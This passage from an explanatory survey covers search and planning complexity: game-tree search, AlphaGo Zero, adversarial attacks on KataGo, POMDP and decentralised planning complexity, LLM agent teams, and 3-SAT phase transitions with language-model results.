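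As in Blocksworld, a large number of positions doesn't by itself make a task hard. Fraenkel illustrates this with nim, in which players take turns removing any number of tokens from one heap and whoever takes the last token wins. With 50 heaps of up to 1,000 tokens there are about 10¹⁵⁰ positions, but perfect play takes only simple arithmetic. The player writes the heap sizes in binary and moves so that every column contains an even number of 1s. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6, or 011, 101 and 110, have this property, so whoever moves next loses against perfect play. Nobody has found a comparable rule for chess. The theorem excludes a fast rule for all n×n boards, but not one that works only on 8×8.

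Perfect play is also a much stricter standard than superhuman play. A perfect player wins from every position where it can force a win. A superhuman player only needs to make fewer or less serious mistakes than its human opponents in the positions that arise. A program can be superhuman without knowing what result perfect play from the starting position would give.

### Looking ahead with alpha-beta pruning

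A chess program can look ahead by trying each legal move, then each reply, and so on. A ply is one move by one player. With 35 legal moves per position, a typical figure for chess, eight plies give 35⁸, or about 2.25 × 10¹², lines of play. A program that examines a million final positions per second would take 26 days to get through them all.

Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer as plain minimax search while examining fewer lines of play. Suppose a program playing White has found that move A keeps the game level. It then considers move B and finds that one of Black's replies wins a rook, with nothing in return for White. Black could choose that reply, so B is worse than A whatever the other replies lead to, and the program can skip them.

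The saving is largest when the program always tries the best move first. To show that White can get at least a certain result, the program needs one good move at each of White's turns and every reply at each of Black's. To show that White can get no more, it needs every move at each of White's turns and one good reply at each of Black's. Each half of the proof therefore branches on only four of the eight plies and contains 35⁴ lines. The two halves share one line, so the total is 35⁴ + 35⁴ − 1 = 3,001,249. The Chessprogramming wiki credits the general formula to Michael Levin in 1961. A common shorthand is 35⁴, about 1.5 million. At a million positions per second, the program searches the full total in about three seconds.

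A program cannot know the best move before searching. Sturtevant (2013) gives an estimate of 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, lines for average move ordering. Good programs order moves much better than that. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, tested strong programs for chess, checkers and Othello. In deeply searched positions where pruning was possible, the first move tried triggered it over 90 to 95 per cent of the time. Recognising positions reached by different move orders reduced the smallest possible chess search by another factor of four at nine plies.

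Ideal pruning roughly doubles the depth a program can reach in a given time, but the work still grows exponentially. Searching a game of 80 plies would still mean examining about 10⁶² lines. Chess programs therefore stop after a limited number of moves and estimate who is ahead. Pruning doesn't change the result of the limited search, but the estimates can be wrong.

### Spending a fixed budget on the promising moves

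Go was much harder to program. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives about 250 moves per position and 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and notes that hand-written estimates of who is ahead had failed. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo combined search with neural networks trained on 30 million positions from human games and on games against itself. It beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games.

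AlphaGo Zero has one network that takes a board position and produces two outputs: a probability for each move, and a value that estimates which player will win. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to decide which lines to explore. It divides its time into many short simulations, each with four steps:

1. Start at the current position and follow moves already in the search tree. At each position, choose the move with the highest sum of its average value so far and an exploration bonus. The bonus grows with the network's probability for the move and shrinks as the search tries the move more often.
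2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it and run the network on it once.
3. Pass the network's value back along the line and update the average value of each move, reversing the sign at each turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other.
4. Start again from the current position. When the budget runs out, play the move that the search tried most often.

A common formula for the bonus is c × P × √N / (1 + n), where P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number of those that tried the move, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. Move A has probability 0.6, an average value of 0.10 and 80 visits, so its score, the average value plus the bonus, is 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.17. Move B has probability 0.05, an average value of 0.30 and 4 visits, so its score is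 0.30 + 0.05 × 10/5 = 0.40. The next simulation tries B, although the network gave it a low probability.

AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move in its training games. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn, so there are about 250 × 250 = 62,500 possible sequences of just two moves, and the search left out nearly all of them. It cannot prove that a move is best, but the number of simulations is fixed in advance and the program can always produce a move.

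*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports an Elo rating of 3,055 for the network alone and 5,185 for the full program with search. A 400-point gap in Elo corresponds to odds of ten to one, so a gap of 2,130 points implies odds of about 200,000 to one in favour of the full program. Nobody tests such odds directly; they are extrapolated from games between programs of intermediate strength. The comparison leaves out what search contributed during training, when the network learned to predict the moves that search selected.

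AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, shogi and Go. In chess it defeated Stockfish, an alpha-beta program, while examining about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's roughly 60 million. The method suits some games less well than others. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) discusses an argument by Zhou and Riis that such agents can become champions without becoming true experts, especially in games like nim, where perfect play depends on a pattern across the whole position. Nim is easy for a program that has the binary rule, but that rule can be hard to learn from self-play.

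### Superhuman programs with exploitable mistakes

Strong average play doesn't guarantee good play against an opponent who looks for weaknesses. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They trained an adversary by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, an open-source Go program that uses AlphaZero's general approach. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

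The adversary was weak enough for human amateurs to beat. It beat KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones around a group of the adversary's stones, then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger to its stones until it was too late to save them. Human experts learned to use the same trick without a computer's help.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developers had added examples of the trick to its training. In the second, the researchers alternated between training attackers and training the defender against them. In the third, they built a Go program that used a different type of network, a vision transformer. They then trained a new adversary against each defended program, and these adversaries won 91, 81 and 78 per cent of games, respectively. The defences worked better against known attacks than against new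 ones, even though most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring attack.

A later network design, ResTNet, combines the usual layers of a Go network with transformer layers, which relate distant parts of the board more directly. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that ResTNet reduced an adversary program's success rate from 70 to 24 per cent, but the rate could be higher for an adversary trained specifically against ResTNet.

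These failures come from gaps in what the network learned, and the EXPTIME theorem neither predicts nor explains them. The theorem implies that any fast program must fail somewhere on sufficiently large boards, but these defeats happened on the ordinary 19×19 board, in positions that competent amateurs can judge correctly.

### Theories of good decisions with limited computation

If perfect play is out of reach, we need another standard for judging an agent. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed one in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He described a decision-maker who examines options one at a time and accepts the first that meets an aspiration level, a standard of what is good enough. This level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. Simon later named this approach satisficing.

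Planning researchers borrowed the word "satisficing" for a search that accepts any valid plan, but Simon's idea is broader because the standard, or aspiration level, can change during the search. A chess program that Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Simon described in 1958 used a simple version. It could set an acceptance level and play the first move whose estimated value reached it. Satisficing explains how an agent can act without comparing every option, but it doesn't determine where the aspiration level should start or how much the agent loses by stopping early.

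Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a more exact standard in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A program is bounded-optimal for a particular machine, set of environments and measure of success if no other program that runs on the same machine does better on average. Suppose one chess program finds a perfect move in ten minutes and another finds a good move in ten seconds. If the rules allow one minute per move, the first runs out of time and loses, so the second is better by this standard.

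Exact bounded optimality is usually hard to prove, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser version. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well on all sufficiently hard problems as any other program does on the original machine.

Some methods give better answers the more time they have, but need to know their time limit before they start. A program can still use such a method when the deadline is unknown by running it for 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeping the latest answer. If the deadline comes after 20 seconds, the program has finished the runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, which took 15 seconds in total. The last finished run always lasts more than a quarter of the available time, so on a machine four times as fast, the program does at least as well as if it had known the deadline.

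Cognitive scientists apply similar reasoning to people. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out the approach in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). The researcher specifies a task, the mental operations available, and the time and effort each operation takes, then works out which strategy gives the best expected result after subtracting a penalty for that time and effort. The researcher then compares this strategy with what people do and revises the assumptions where the two differ.

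For example, suppose a player wins half their games when looking two plies ahead, 60 per cent at four plies and 64 per cent at six. If looking two plies further is worth the effort only when it adds more than five percentage points, the player should look four plies ahead, because going from two to four adds ten points and going from four to six adds only four. If time pressure raises the threshold to 12 points, the player should stop at two.

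A worst-case bound doesn't predict when an agent will stop searching, which moves it will examine first or how its errors will change under time pressure. Resource-rational analysis can predict all of these, but only after the researcher has chosen the operations and the penalty for using each one. If the researcher makes those choices after seeing the data, almost any behaviour can look rational. The theory also doesn't prove that people or programs can find the best strategy, and finding it may be intractable too. Patricia Rich, Iris van Rooij and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding a well-adapted collection of simple decision rules for an arbitrary environment is intractable.

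### How far people plan ahead

Chess is too complex for precise estimates of how far people look ahead, while many laboratory tasks are too simple to require deep planning. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), Bas van Opheusden, Ionatan Kuperwajs and colleagues therefore measured human planning in a game where two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has roughly 10¹⁶ possible positions, but people can learn it in a minute.

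The researchers built a computer model of a player. It scores a position by counting features such as two or three pieces in a row with room for a fourth, and extends the line of play that currently looks best. It discards moves that score much worse than the best one, sometimes misses a feature, and eventually stops searching and makes a move. They adjusted the model's settings until it matched each person's choices as closely as possible, and defined planning depth as the average length of the best line of play that the fitted model found.

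In one laboratory experiment, 30 people played over five sessions. The researchers also used data from a mobile version of the game, with about 1.2 million users and 10.9 million games. Planning depth increased with expertise in both settings. The model also predicted response times and eye movements, which is some evidence that it captures how people choose moves as well as which moves they choose. In a separate memory test, experts reconstructed board positions more accurately than novices did.

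These depths are estimates that depend on the model, since nobody can directly observe how many moves a person considers. The results fit Simon's proposal that people search selectively and stop early. They don't show that people stop at the best point, because the researchers fitted the stopping rule to the players' moves and didn't derive it by weighing the benefits of thinking longer against the time and effort required.

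## Planning with hidden information and with teammates

Chess and Go players can see the whole board, but many agents have to act without seeing everything that matters, and some have to work with partners who have seen different things. Hidden information makes planning harder. When partners also have separate information, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case of the planning problem, even if P = NP.

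### The tiger problem

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain planning under uncertainty with an agent in front of two closed doors. A tiger is behind one door and a reward is behind the other, and both arrangements are equally likely. The agent can open either door or listen. It earns 10 points for opening the safe door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door, and loses 1 for listening. When it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85 per cent of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

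Suppose first that the doors are made of glass, so the agent can always see the tiger. The problem is then a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has four parts:

- a set of states (tiger on the left, tiger on the right)
- a set of actions
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action
- the expected immediate reward for each action in each state.

The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so the agent gains nothing by remembering the past. A policy gives an action for each state and, if the horizon is limited, for each number of steps left. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, either over a fixed horizon or over an unlimited future in which a discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards.

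With a fixed horizon, the planner can work backwards. When one step is left, it chooses the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. When two steps are left, it adds to each action's immediate reward the average value of the states that might follow, using the values it has just computed. For 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, this takes about a billion simple operations (100 × 10 × 1,000 × 1,000).

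### Acting on a belief

With wooden doors, the agent cannot see the state. The problem is now a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which adds a set of observations and the probability of each one, given the action and the state that results. In place of the state, the agent can keep a belief, which assigns a probability to every state. After action a and observation o, it computes the new belief b′ from the old belief b:

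b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

Here T is the probability of moving from state s to state s′, and O is the probability of observing o in s′. Dividing by P, the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the agent starts at 50 per cent for each side, listens, and hears the tiger on the left. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the sum equals the old belief. The left side gets 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 and the right side gets 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. These add up to 0.5, so the new belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.425 ÷ 0.5 = 0.85. If the agent hears the tiger on the left again, the belief rises to about 0.97. If it hears the tiger on the right instead, the belief returns to 0.5.

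If p is the belief that the tiger is on the left, opening the right door earns 10p − 100(1 − p) points on average. This average is −45 at the start, −6.5 after one growl on the left and +6.7 after two. Kaelbling and colleagues found that when the task continues indefinitely and later rewards are discounted, the best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65 per cent accurate, the required difference rises to five.

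A correctly computed belief contains everything in the agent's history that bears on future rewards, so a planner can treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. But there can be a different belief for every possible history. In the tiger problem, twenty listens can produce 2²⁰, or about a million, sequences of growls. The problem is easy because only the difference between the number of left and right growls matters, which leaves 21 beliefs, but other problems may not simplify in this way.

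### From polynomial time to undecidability

The complexity of planning depends on what the agents can see, how far ahead they plan and how the input describes the problem. The table below gives the complexity of deciding whether some policy achieves at least a given expected reward. The input lists every state unless otherwise noted.

| Who sees what | Horizon | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One agent sees the state | Shorter than the number of states | P-complete |
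| One agent sees the state, compact description | Unrestricted | EXPTIME-complete |
| One agent sees only observations | Shorter than the number of states | PSPACE-complete |
| One agent sees only observations | Infinite | Undecidable |
| Two or more agents, each with its own observations | Shorter than the number of states | NEXP-complete |

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved the P-complete and PSPACE-complete results in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). P-completeness suggests that even a huge number of parallel processors could not make planning dramatically faster. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that parallel processors can make it dramatically faster when each action has only one possible outcome.

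A plan for an agent with hidden information is a policy tree. It gives a first action, then a second action for each possible observation, and so on. In the tiger problem with four steps, the tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 places to fill with one of three actions, which gives 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 trees. In general, with |A| actions, |O| observations and a horizon of h, the number of trees is

|A|^((|O|ʰ − 1)/(|O| − 1)).

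A planner can choose the best action for each history separately, without comparing whole trees, because what the agent should do after hearing the tiger on the left doesn't depend on what it would have done after hearing it on the right. For four steps, this takes 3 + 18 + 108 + 648 = 777 evaluations of an action. The number still grows exponentially with the horizon, but the planner needs to keep only one history in memory at a time, which is why the problem is in PSPACE.

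The problem is also PSPACE-hard, because it can encode the logic game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a formula and one of them wants it to be true. The formula is a list of conditions that must all hold. The agent plays the side that wants it true, and the other side's variables are set at random. One condition is also picked at random at the start. The agent sees every value as it is set but never learns which condition was picked, and it earns 1 point at the end if that condition holds. If the agent could see the condition, it could ignore all the others. Because it can't, it can expect a full point only if its choices make every condition true however the random variables are set, so the planning problem has the same answer as the logic game. The list of states is short because a state only has to record the hidden condition, whether it already holds, which variable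 is set next and whether the agent sets it.

With an infinite or indefinite horizon, no algorithm solves every case of the problem. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this for both discounted and undiscounted rewards in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*. Their result concerns exact questions, such as whether any policy beats a given threshold. With discounting, a planner can still approximate the best possible value because rewards in the far future hardly count. If each step multiplies the weight of a reward by 0.95 and no reward exceeds 100 points, everything after the first 238 steps changes the total by at most 0.01. A planner can therefore settle any case in which the best possible value is clearly above or below the threshold, although this may take impractically long. It may never settle a case where the two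 are exactly equal.

### Why separate observations make planning harder

In the two-agent version of the door problem, the agents earn the reward only if both open the safe door in the same step. Each hears its own growls, with independent errors. The agents can agree on a pair of policies beforehand, but they cannot talk to each other once the task starts. This is a decentralised POMDP, in which the agents share one reward but each chooses its actions from its own observations alone.

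Suppose agent 1 has heard the tiger on the left twice. Given what it has heard, there is a 97 per cent chance that the tiger is on the left, but only a 70 per cent chance that agent 2 has also heard it there twice. There is a 26 per cent chance that agent 2 has heard one growl on each side, and a 4 per cent chance that it has heard two on the right. Whether agent 1 should open the right-hand door depends on what agent 2 would do in each case, and what agent 2 should do depends on agent 1's policy. The planner can no longer choose the best action for one history at a time, because changing the action for one history can change the best action for another.

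*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief. A single agent's belief summarises all the evidence available to it, but two agents with separate evidence share no such summary.

At a horizon of four, each agent has 14,348,907 policy trees, so there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ joint policies. That number alone doesn't explain the jump in complexity. A single controller that hears both sets of growls and chooses both actions has nine joint actions and four joint observations, which allow 9⁸⁵, or about 10⁸¹, policy trees. Yet its planning problem is in an easier class, because it can choose the best joint action for each history separately. For four steps, that takes about 432,000 evaluations.

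In 2002 Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this control problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. They showed that it belongs to NEXP by treating the joint policy as a certificate. The policy may be exponentially long, but a program can write it down and compute its expected reward in exponential time.

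To show that it is NEXP-hard, they translate a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle asks whether tiles of given types can fill an n-by-n board when only certain types may lie next to each other. The input writes n in binary, so 21 digits are enough to describe a board with more than 10¹² squares. The translation works as follows:

1. Chance picks two squares and tells each agent about one of them, digit by digit.
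2. Both agents name a tile for their own square at the same moment.
3. The agents lose points if they name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that may not touch for neighbouring squares.

Neither agent knows which square the other received, so they can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both answer from one valid tiling that they agreed on in advance. Such a policy exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

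The task cannot have a separate state for every pair of squares, because that would make it exponentially larger than the puzzle. Bernstein and colleagues' task therefore stores only one digit of each location. The agents must later repeat their locations digit by digit, and the task penalises an agent that gets the stored digit wrong. Since the agents don't know which digit that is, they have to repeat all of them truthfully, and the task can compare the two squares as they do so.

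The theorem holds even if the two agents' observations together always reveal the exact state. It also doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, because P is known to differ from NEXP. But it is a worst-case result about finding policies that meet an exact reward threshold.

Communication can remove the difficulty if every agent learns every observation immediately and without penalty, because the team is then equivalent to the single controller. Partial sharing may help much less. Bernstein and colleagues describe an earlier method for agents that share their information every K steps, in which the number of states the planner must consider grows doubly exponentially with K. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any class they studied. When messages are limited or carry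 a penalty, the agents also have to plan what to send and when.

Goldman and Zilberstein also identified easier kinds of teamwork. Their classes of problems range in complexity from NEXP down to P, depending on features such as whether one agent's actions affect another's situation. For two classes in which the agents work towards set goals, they gave algorithms that find an optimal joint policy in polynomial time.

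### What a simulator or better observations can do

Some planning problems have too many states to list, but a program can still simulate them. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) gave a method whose running time doesn't depend on the number of states. The method assumes that the agent can see the current state, has a simulator that returns a random next state and reward for any state and action, and needs only a near-optimal action.

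From the current state, the planner simulates each action a fixed number of times, and it does the same from every state it reaches until it has looked far enough ahead. It then works backwards, averaging the samples for each action and choosing the action with the best average. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of states, because the samples only have to estimate an average, just as an opinion poll of a large country needs no more respondents than a poll of a small one.

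With three actions and ten samples of each, looking four steps ahead takes 30 + 900 + 27,000 + 810,000 = 837,930 calls to the simulator. The number of calls is the same for a thousand states or 10¹⁸, but it grows exponentially with the number of steps. Eight steps take about 680 billion calls, and the 238 steps in the discounting example would take about 10³⁵¹. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the agent can ignore the distant future. Programs such as AlphaGo Zero look further ahead, but without this guarantee.

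Informative observations can make planning with hidden information easier. Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi studied this case in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022). They assume that the planner knows all the probabilities in the problem, the horizon is finite and a near-optimal policy is enough. They also assume that clearly different beliefs about the state always lead to clearly different probabilities for the agent's next observation.

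An 85 per cent accurate growl meets this last condition, but one that is right half the time doesn't, because it carries no information. The original tiger problem doesn't strictly qualify, because the agent learns nothing about the tiger's new position from opening a door. A version in which the agent hears a growl after every action would qualify.

When each observation is informative, recent evidence soon outweighs old evidence. The agent can then act almost optimally by remembering a short run of recent events, so its policy doesn't need a separate entry for every possible history. Golowich and his co-authors showed that, in this case, a near-optimal policy has a description of quasi-polynomial length and a planner can find one in quasi-polynomial time.

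Quasi-polynomial growth is faster than polynomial growth but slower than exponential growth. One example is n raised to the power log₂ n, which is about 10³⁰ for n = 1,024, compared with about 10³⁰⁸ for 2ⁿ. The result is a large theoretical improvement, but it doesn't by itself provide a fast planner. The improvement also depends on how informative the observations are, and the required memory grows as they become noisier.

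### Teams of language-model agents

Developers now build teams of language-model agents that exchange written messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines when such teams do better than a single agent. A revised version covers 260 combinations of model, task set and team design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and a program joined their outputs. In centralised teams, one agent directed the others. In decentralised teams, the agents debated with one another. Hybrid teams had a director but also allowed some direct discussion between members. Every design had the same instructions, tools and total budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The table shows changes relative to the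 single agent's success rate, averaged over models.

| Task set | Type of work | Single agent's success | Change with a team, worst to best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on websites | 31.8% | −35% to +9.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% to +1.7% |
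| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
| PlanCraft | Making items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% to −39.1% |

Financial analysis divides easily into parts: one agent can read the news while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations, and a directing agent combines their findings. Centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. In PlanCraft, however, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work. The messages between agents used tokens that a single agent could have spent on the task.

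Teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, averaged over all six task sets and all team designs. Kim and colleagues also report that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but its statistical support is weaker than that suggests. In their strictest test, which allows for similarities between results from the same task set, the effect that remains significant is that success is higher on tasks where a single agent does well. The interaction between single-agent success and team size, which would measure the claimed effect directly, is not significant in that test. The 45 per cent rule did fit 94 per cent of 16 further combinations of model and task set, but each combination used only 20 tasks.

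The full statistical model explained about 37 per cent of the variation in results that were not used to fit it. It is better at ranking team designs for a familiar kind of task than at predicting success on a new kind. The language models in the main experiments, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest available.

A later study, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), varied the number of agents developing applications together. Token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents and rose in larger teams, while the team's total rose as teams grew. These figures measure token use, so they don't show that eight agents produce the best software.

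The NEXP theorem doesn't explain the losses on sequential tasks. All the agents in PlanCraft could see the state of the game, so they lacked the separate observations that make decentralised planning hard. Teams made their largest gains on the financial tasks, where the agents did collect different information. The agents could also exchange messages, and nobody asked them to find an optimal joint policy.

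The setting Kim and colleagues studied partly resembles the theorem's. They argue that a team has to compress what each member knows into short messages, so members can end up with different pictures of the task, which is a form of separate information. But the experiment changed the number of agents, the messages and each agent's share of the budget at once. A closer test of the theorem's mechanism would keep the task, team and budget the same and vary only how much of the others' observations each agent can see.

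## Random logic puzzles and the location of hard instances

A worst-case bound doesn't show which instances are hard or how common they are. Since the early 1990s, researchers have studied both questions by running a solver on many random instances and recording which ones slow it down. Their standard test problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some setting of yes/no variables meets every condition on a list. The hard instances are concentrated in a narrow band, where there are just enough conditions to make it uncertain whether a solution exists.

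### Solving a small instance

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) turns 3-SAT into a puzzle about ordering food for a group. Each dish is a variable, which is true if the group orders it. Each person is a clause, a condition with three alternatives. A person is satisfied if the group orders a dish they like or leaves out one they dislike. One example in the paper has six people and five dishes.

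| Person | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|
| Jay | nachos, ratatouille | pie |
| Ada | pie | burger, ravioli |
| Zoe | ravioli | pie, burger |
| Arun | ratatouille | pie, nachos |
| Ula | ratatouille | ravioli, nachos |
| Ying | nachos, ratatouille | burger |

Ordering ratatouille satisfies Jay, Arun, Ula and Ying, and leaving out the burger satisfies Ada and Zoe. Of the 32 possible orders, 16 satisfy everyone.

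A backtracking solver finds such an order by guessing and working out what follows from each guess. Suppose it starts by ordering the burger and the ravioli. Only pie can now satisfy Ada, so the solver adds pie without guessing. If it then leaves out ratatouille, Jay needs nachos, but Arun needs nachos left out. This is a contradiction, so the solver goes back to its last guess and orders ratatouille, which satisfies everyone. Modern solvers also record the cause of each contradiction as a new clause, which stops them from running into it again. The number of guesses is a common measure of how hard an instance is for a solver.

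### The peak in difficulty

*Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, 1991) examines why many NP-complete problems are usually easy in practice. One of its test cases was the road problem described earlier, which asks for a round trip through every town using only existing roads. The researchers generated random maps with different numbers of roads and ran a backtracking search on 20 maps at each setting. With few roads, the search soon established that there was no round trip, and with many roads it soon found one. It was much slower in between, where round trips become likely. For N towns, the theoretical value of this point is an average of about ln N + ln ln N roads per town, or roughly six for 100 towns.

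They also studied graph colouring, where linked nodes must have different colours. Earlier researchers had called this problem "almost always easy". Cheeseman and his co-authors first simplified each graph, for example by removing any node with fewer neighbours than there are colours, because some colour is always left for it. These simplifications made trivial every "hard" graph they had built by hand. Among the random graphs that could not be simplified further, the hardest to colour with three colours had about 5.4 neighbours per node.

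*Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) found the same pattern in 3-SAT. When the number of variables was fixed and the number of random clauses varied, the solver's effort peaked at about 4.3 clauses per variable, where about half of the formulas had a solution. Formulas with more or fewer clauses per variable were mostly easy. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) repeated the experiment with a more modern solver, MiniSat. With 75 variables, the peak was at a ratio of about 4.26, or roughly 320 clauses.

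Each extra clause removes solutions, but it also helps the solver detect a bad guess. Most guesses can lead to a solution when there are few clauses, because there are so many solutions. With many clauses, a bad guess soon produces a contradiction and the solver can abandon it. Near the peak, there are few solutions or none, but many settings meet nearly every clause, so the solver may set most of the variables before it detects that an early guess was wrong. The shortage of solutions is only part of the explanation, because some search methods show the same peak even among instances with equal numbers of solutions.

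A short calculation shows how quickly solutions run out. A clause on three different variables excludes one of the eight ways to set them, so a random setting meets the clause with probability 7/8. With n variables and m clauses, the average number of solutions is

2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ.

For 100 variables, this gives an average of about 3 × 10¹⁸ solutions with 200 clauses, 219,000 with 427 and 0.00002 with 600. The average falls below one at about 5.19 clauses per variable, so hardly any large formula above that ratio has a solution. Most formulas stop having solutions at a lower ratio, but a few with a huge number of solutions keep the average high.

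A method from statistical physics predicts that the transition is near 4.267 clauses per variable. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026) presents a proof that nearly all large formulas with 4.268 clauses per variable have no solution. Ehud Friedgut had already proved that the transition becomes sharper as formulas grow, but nobody has proved that it settles at a fixed ratio for 3-SAT.

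Cheeseman and his co-authors conjectured that every NP-complete problem has a transition of this kind, with the hard instances near it. They also conjectured that problems in P have no transition, or have one only at a fixed, small size. The second conjecture is wrong, because random 2-SAT, which has two alternatives per clause, is in P but has a transition at one clause per variable. A sudden change from solvable to unsolvable therefore doesn't by itself make a problem hard.

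Some instances far from the peak are also very hard. In *The Satisfiability Constraint Gap*, Gent and Walsh (1994) found formulas with relatively few clauses that were orders of magnitude harder than those in the middle of the transition. Gent and Walsh (1996) confirmed that random 3-SAT has a region where instances are usually easy but occasionally extraordinarily hard. A graph of median difficulty doesn't show these rare cases.

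### Random planning tasks

Tom Bylander applied this approach to planning in *A probabilistic analysis of propositional STRIPS planning* (1996). He generated random STRIPS tasks with different numbers of actions. The share of tasks that have a plan rises from almost none to almost all as the number of actions grows. Away from this transition, two simple programs settled nearly every task. One looked for a goal that no action could achieve, which proves that there is no plan. The other kept choosing actions that brought it closer to the goal and never backtracked. Neither could settle the tasks near the transition.

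Rintanen (2004), in *Phase Transitions in Classical Planning*, tested full planners on those harder tasks. He first corrected a flaw in Bylander's method. If the number of actions per fact stays fixed, larger tasks are increasingly likely to include a goal that no action can achieve, which makes them trivially unsolvable. In one of his two alternatives, every fact appears among the actions' effects about equally often. Each action has three preconditions and two effects, and the goal is to reverse the value of every fact.

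With 20 facts there are only about a million states, so a separate program could search them all to find which tasks had a plan. Among the solvable tasks, the hardest had about two actions per fact. Unlike in 3-SAT, this peak in difficulty was not near the point where half of the tasks were solvable. Rintanen had no running times for unsolvable tasks, so the experiment doesn't establish how hard it is to prove that a task has no plan.

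The fastest planner translates planning into satisfiability. It solved most 20-fact tasks in a fraction of a second, although two took about 15 and 24 minutes. A planner called FF, which searches through states using an estimate of the distance to the goal, did much worse on larger tasks. It solved only 4.3 per cent of the hardest 40-fact tasks within ten minutes, counting only those that the satisfiability planner had solved. Rintanen argues that FF did worse because it has to go through states one at a time when its estimate is misleading, while a satisfiability solver can rule out many at once.

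Planners like FF had become popular because they did well on the standard test tasks. Rintanen points out that simple special-purpose methods can solve many of those tasks in polynomial time. The choice of test tasks therefore heavily affects which planner looks best.

### Language models on random formulas

Hazra and colleagues tested five language models on about 5,000 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 10 variables and between 1 and 11 clauses per variable. They presented the formulas either as menu puzzles or as lists of numbers, and the models had to find a solution or report that there was none. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1, which had been trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

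On the menu puzzles, the first four models did well at low and high ratios, but their accuracy fell to about 10 per cent in the hard region, defined as the range of ratios where some formulas have a solution and others don't. R1's accuracy also fell there, but it was still higher than the other models' accuracy in the easy regions. On 2-SAT, R1 was nearly perfect at every ratio, while the others did worse near the transition.

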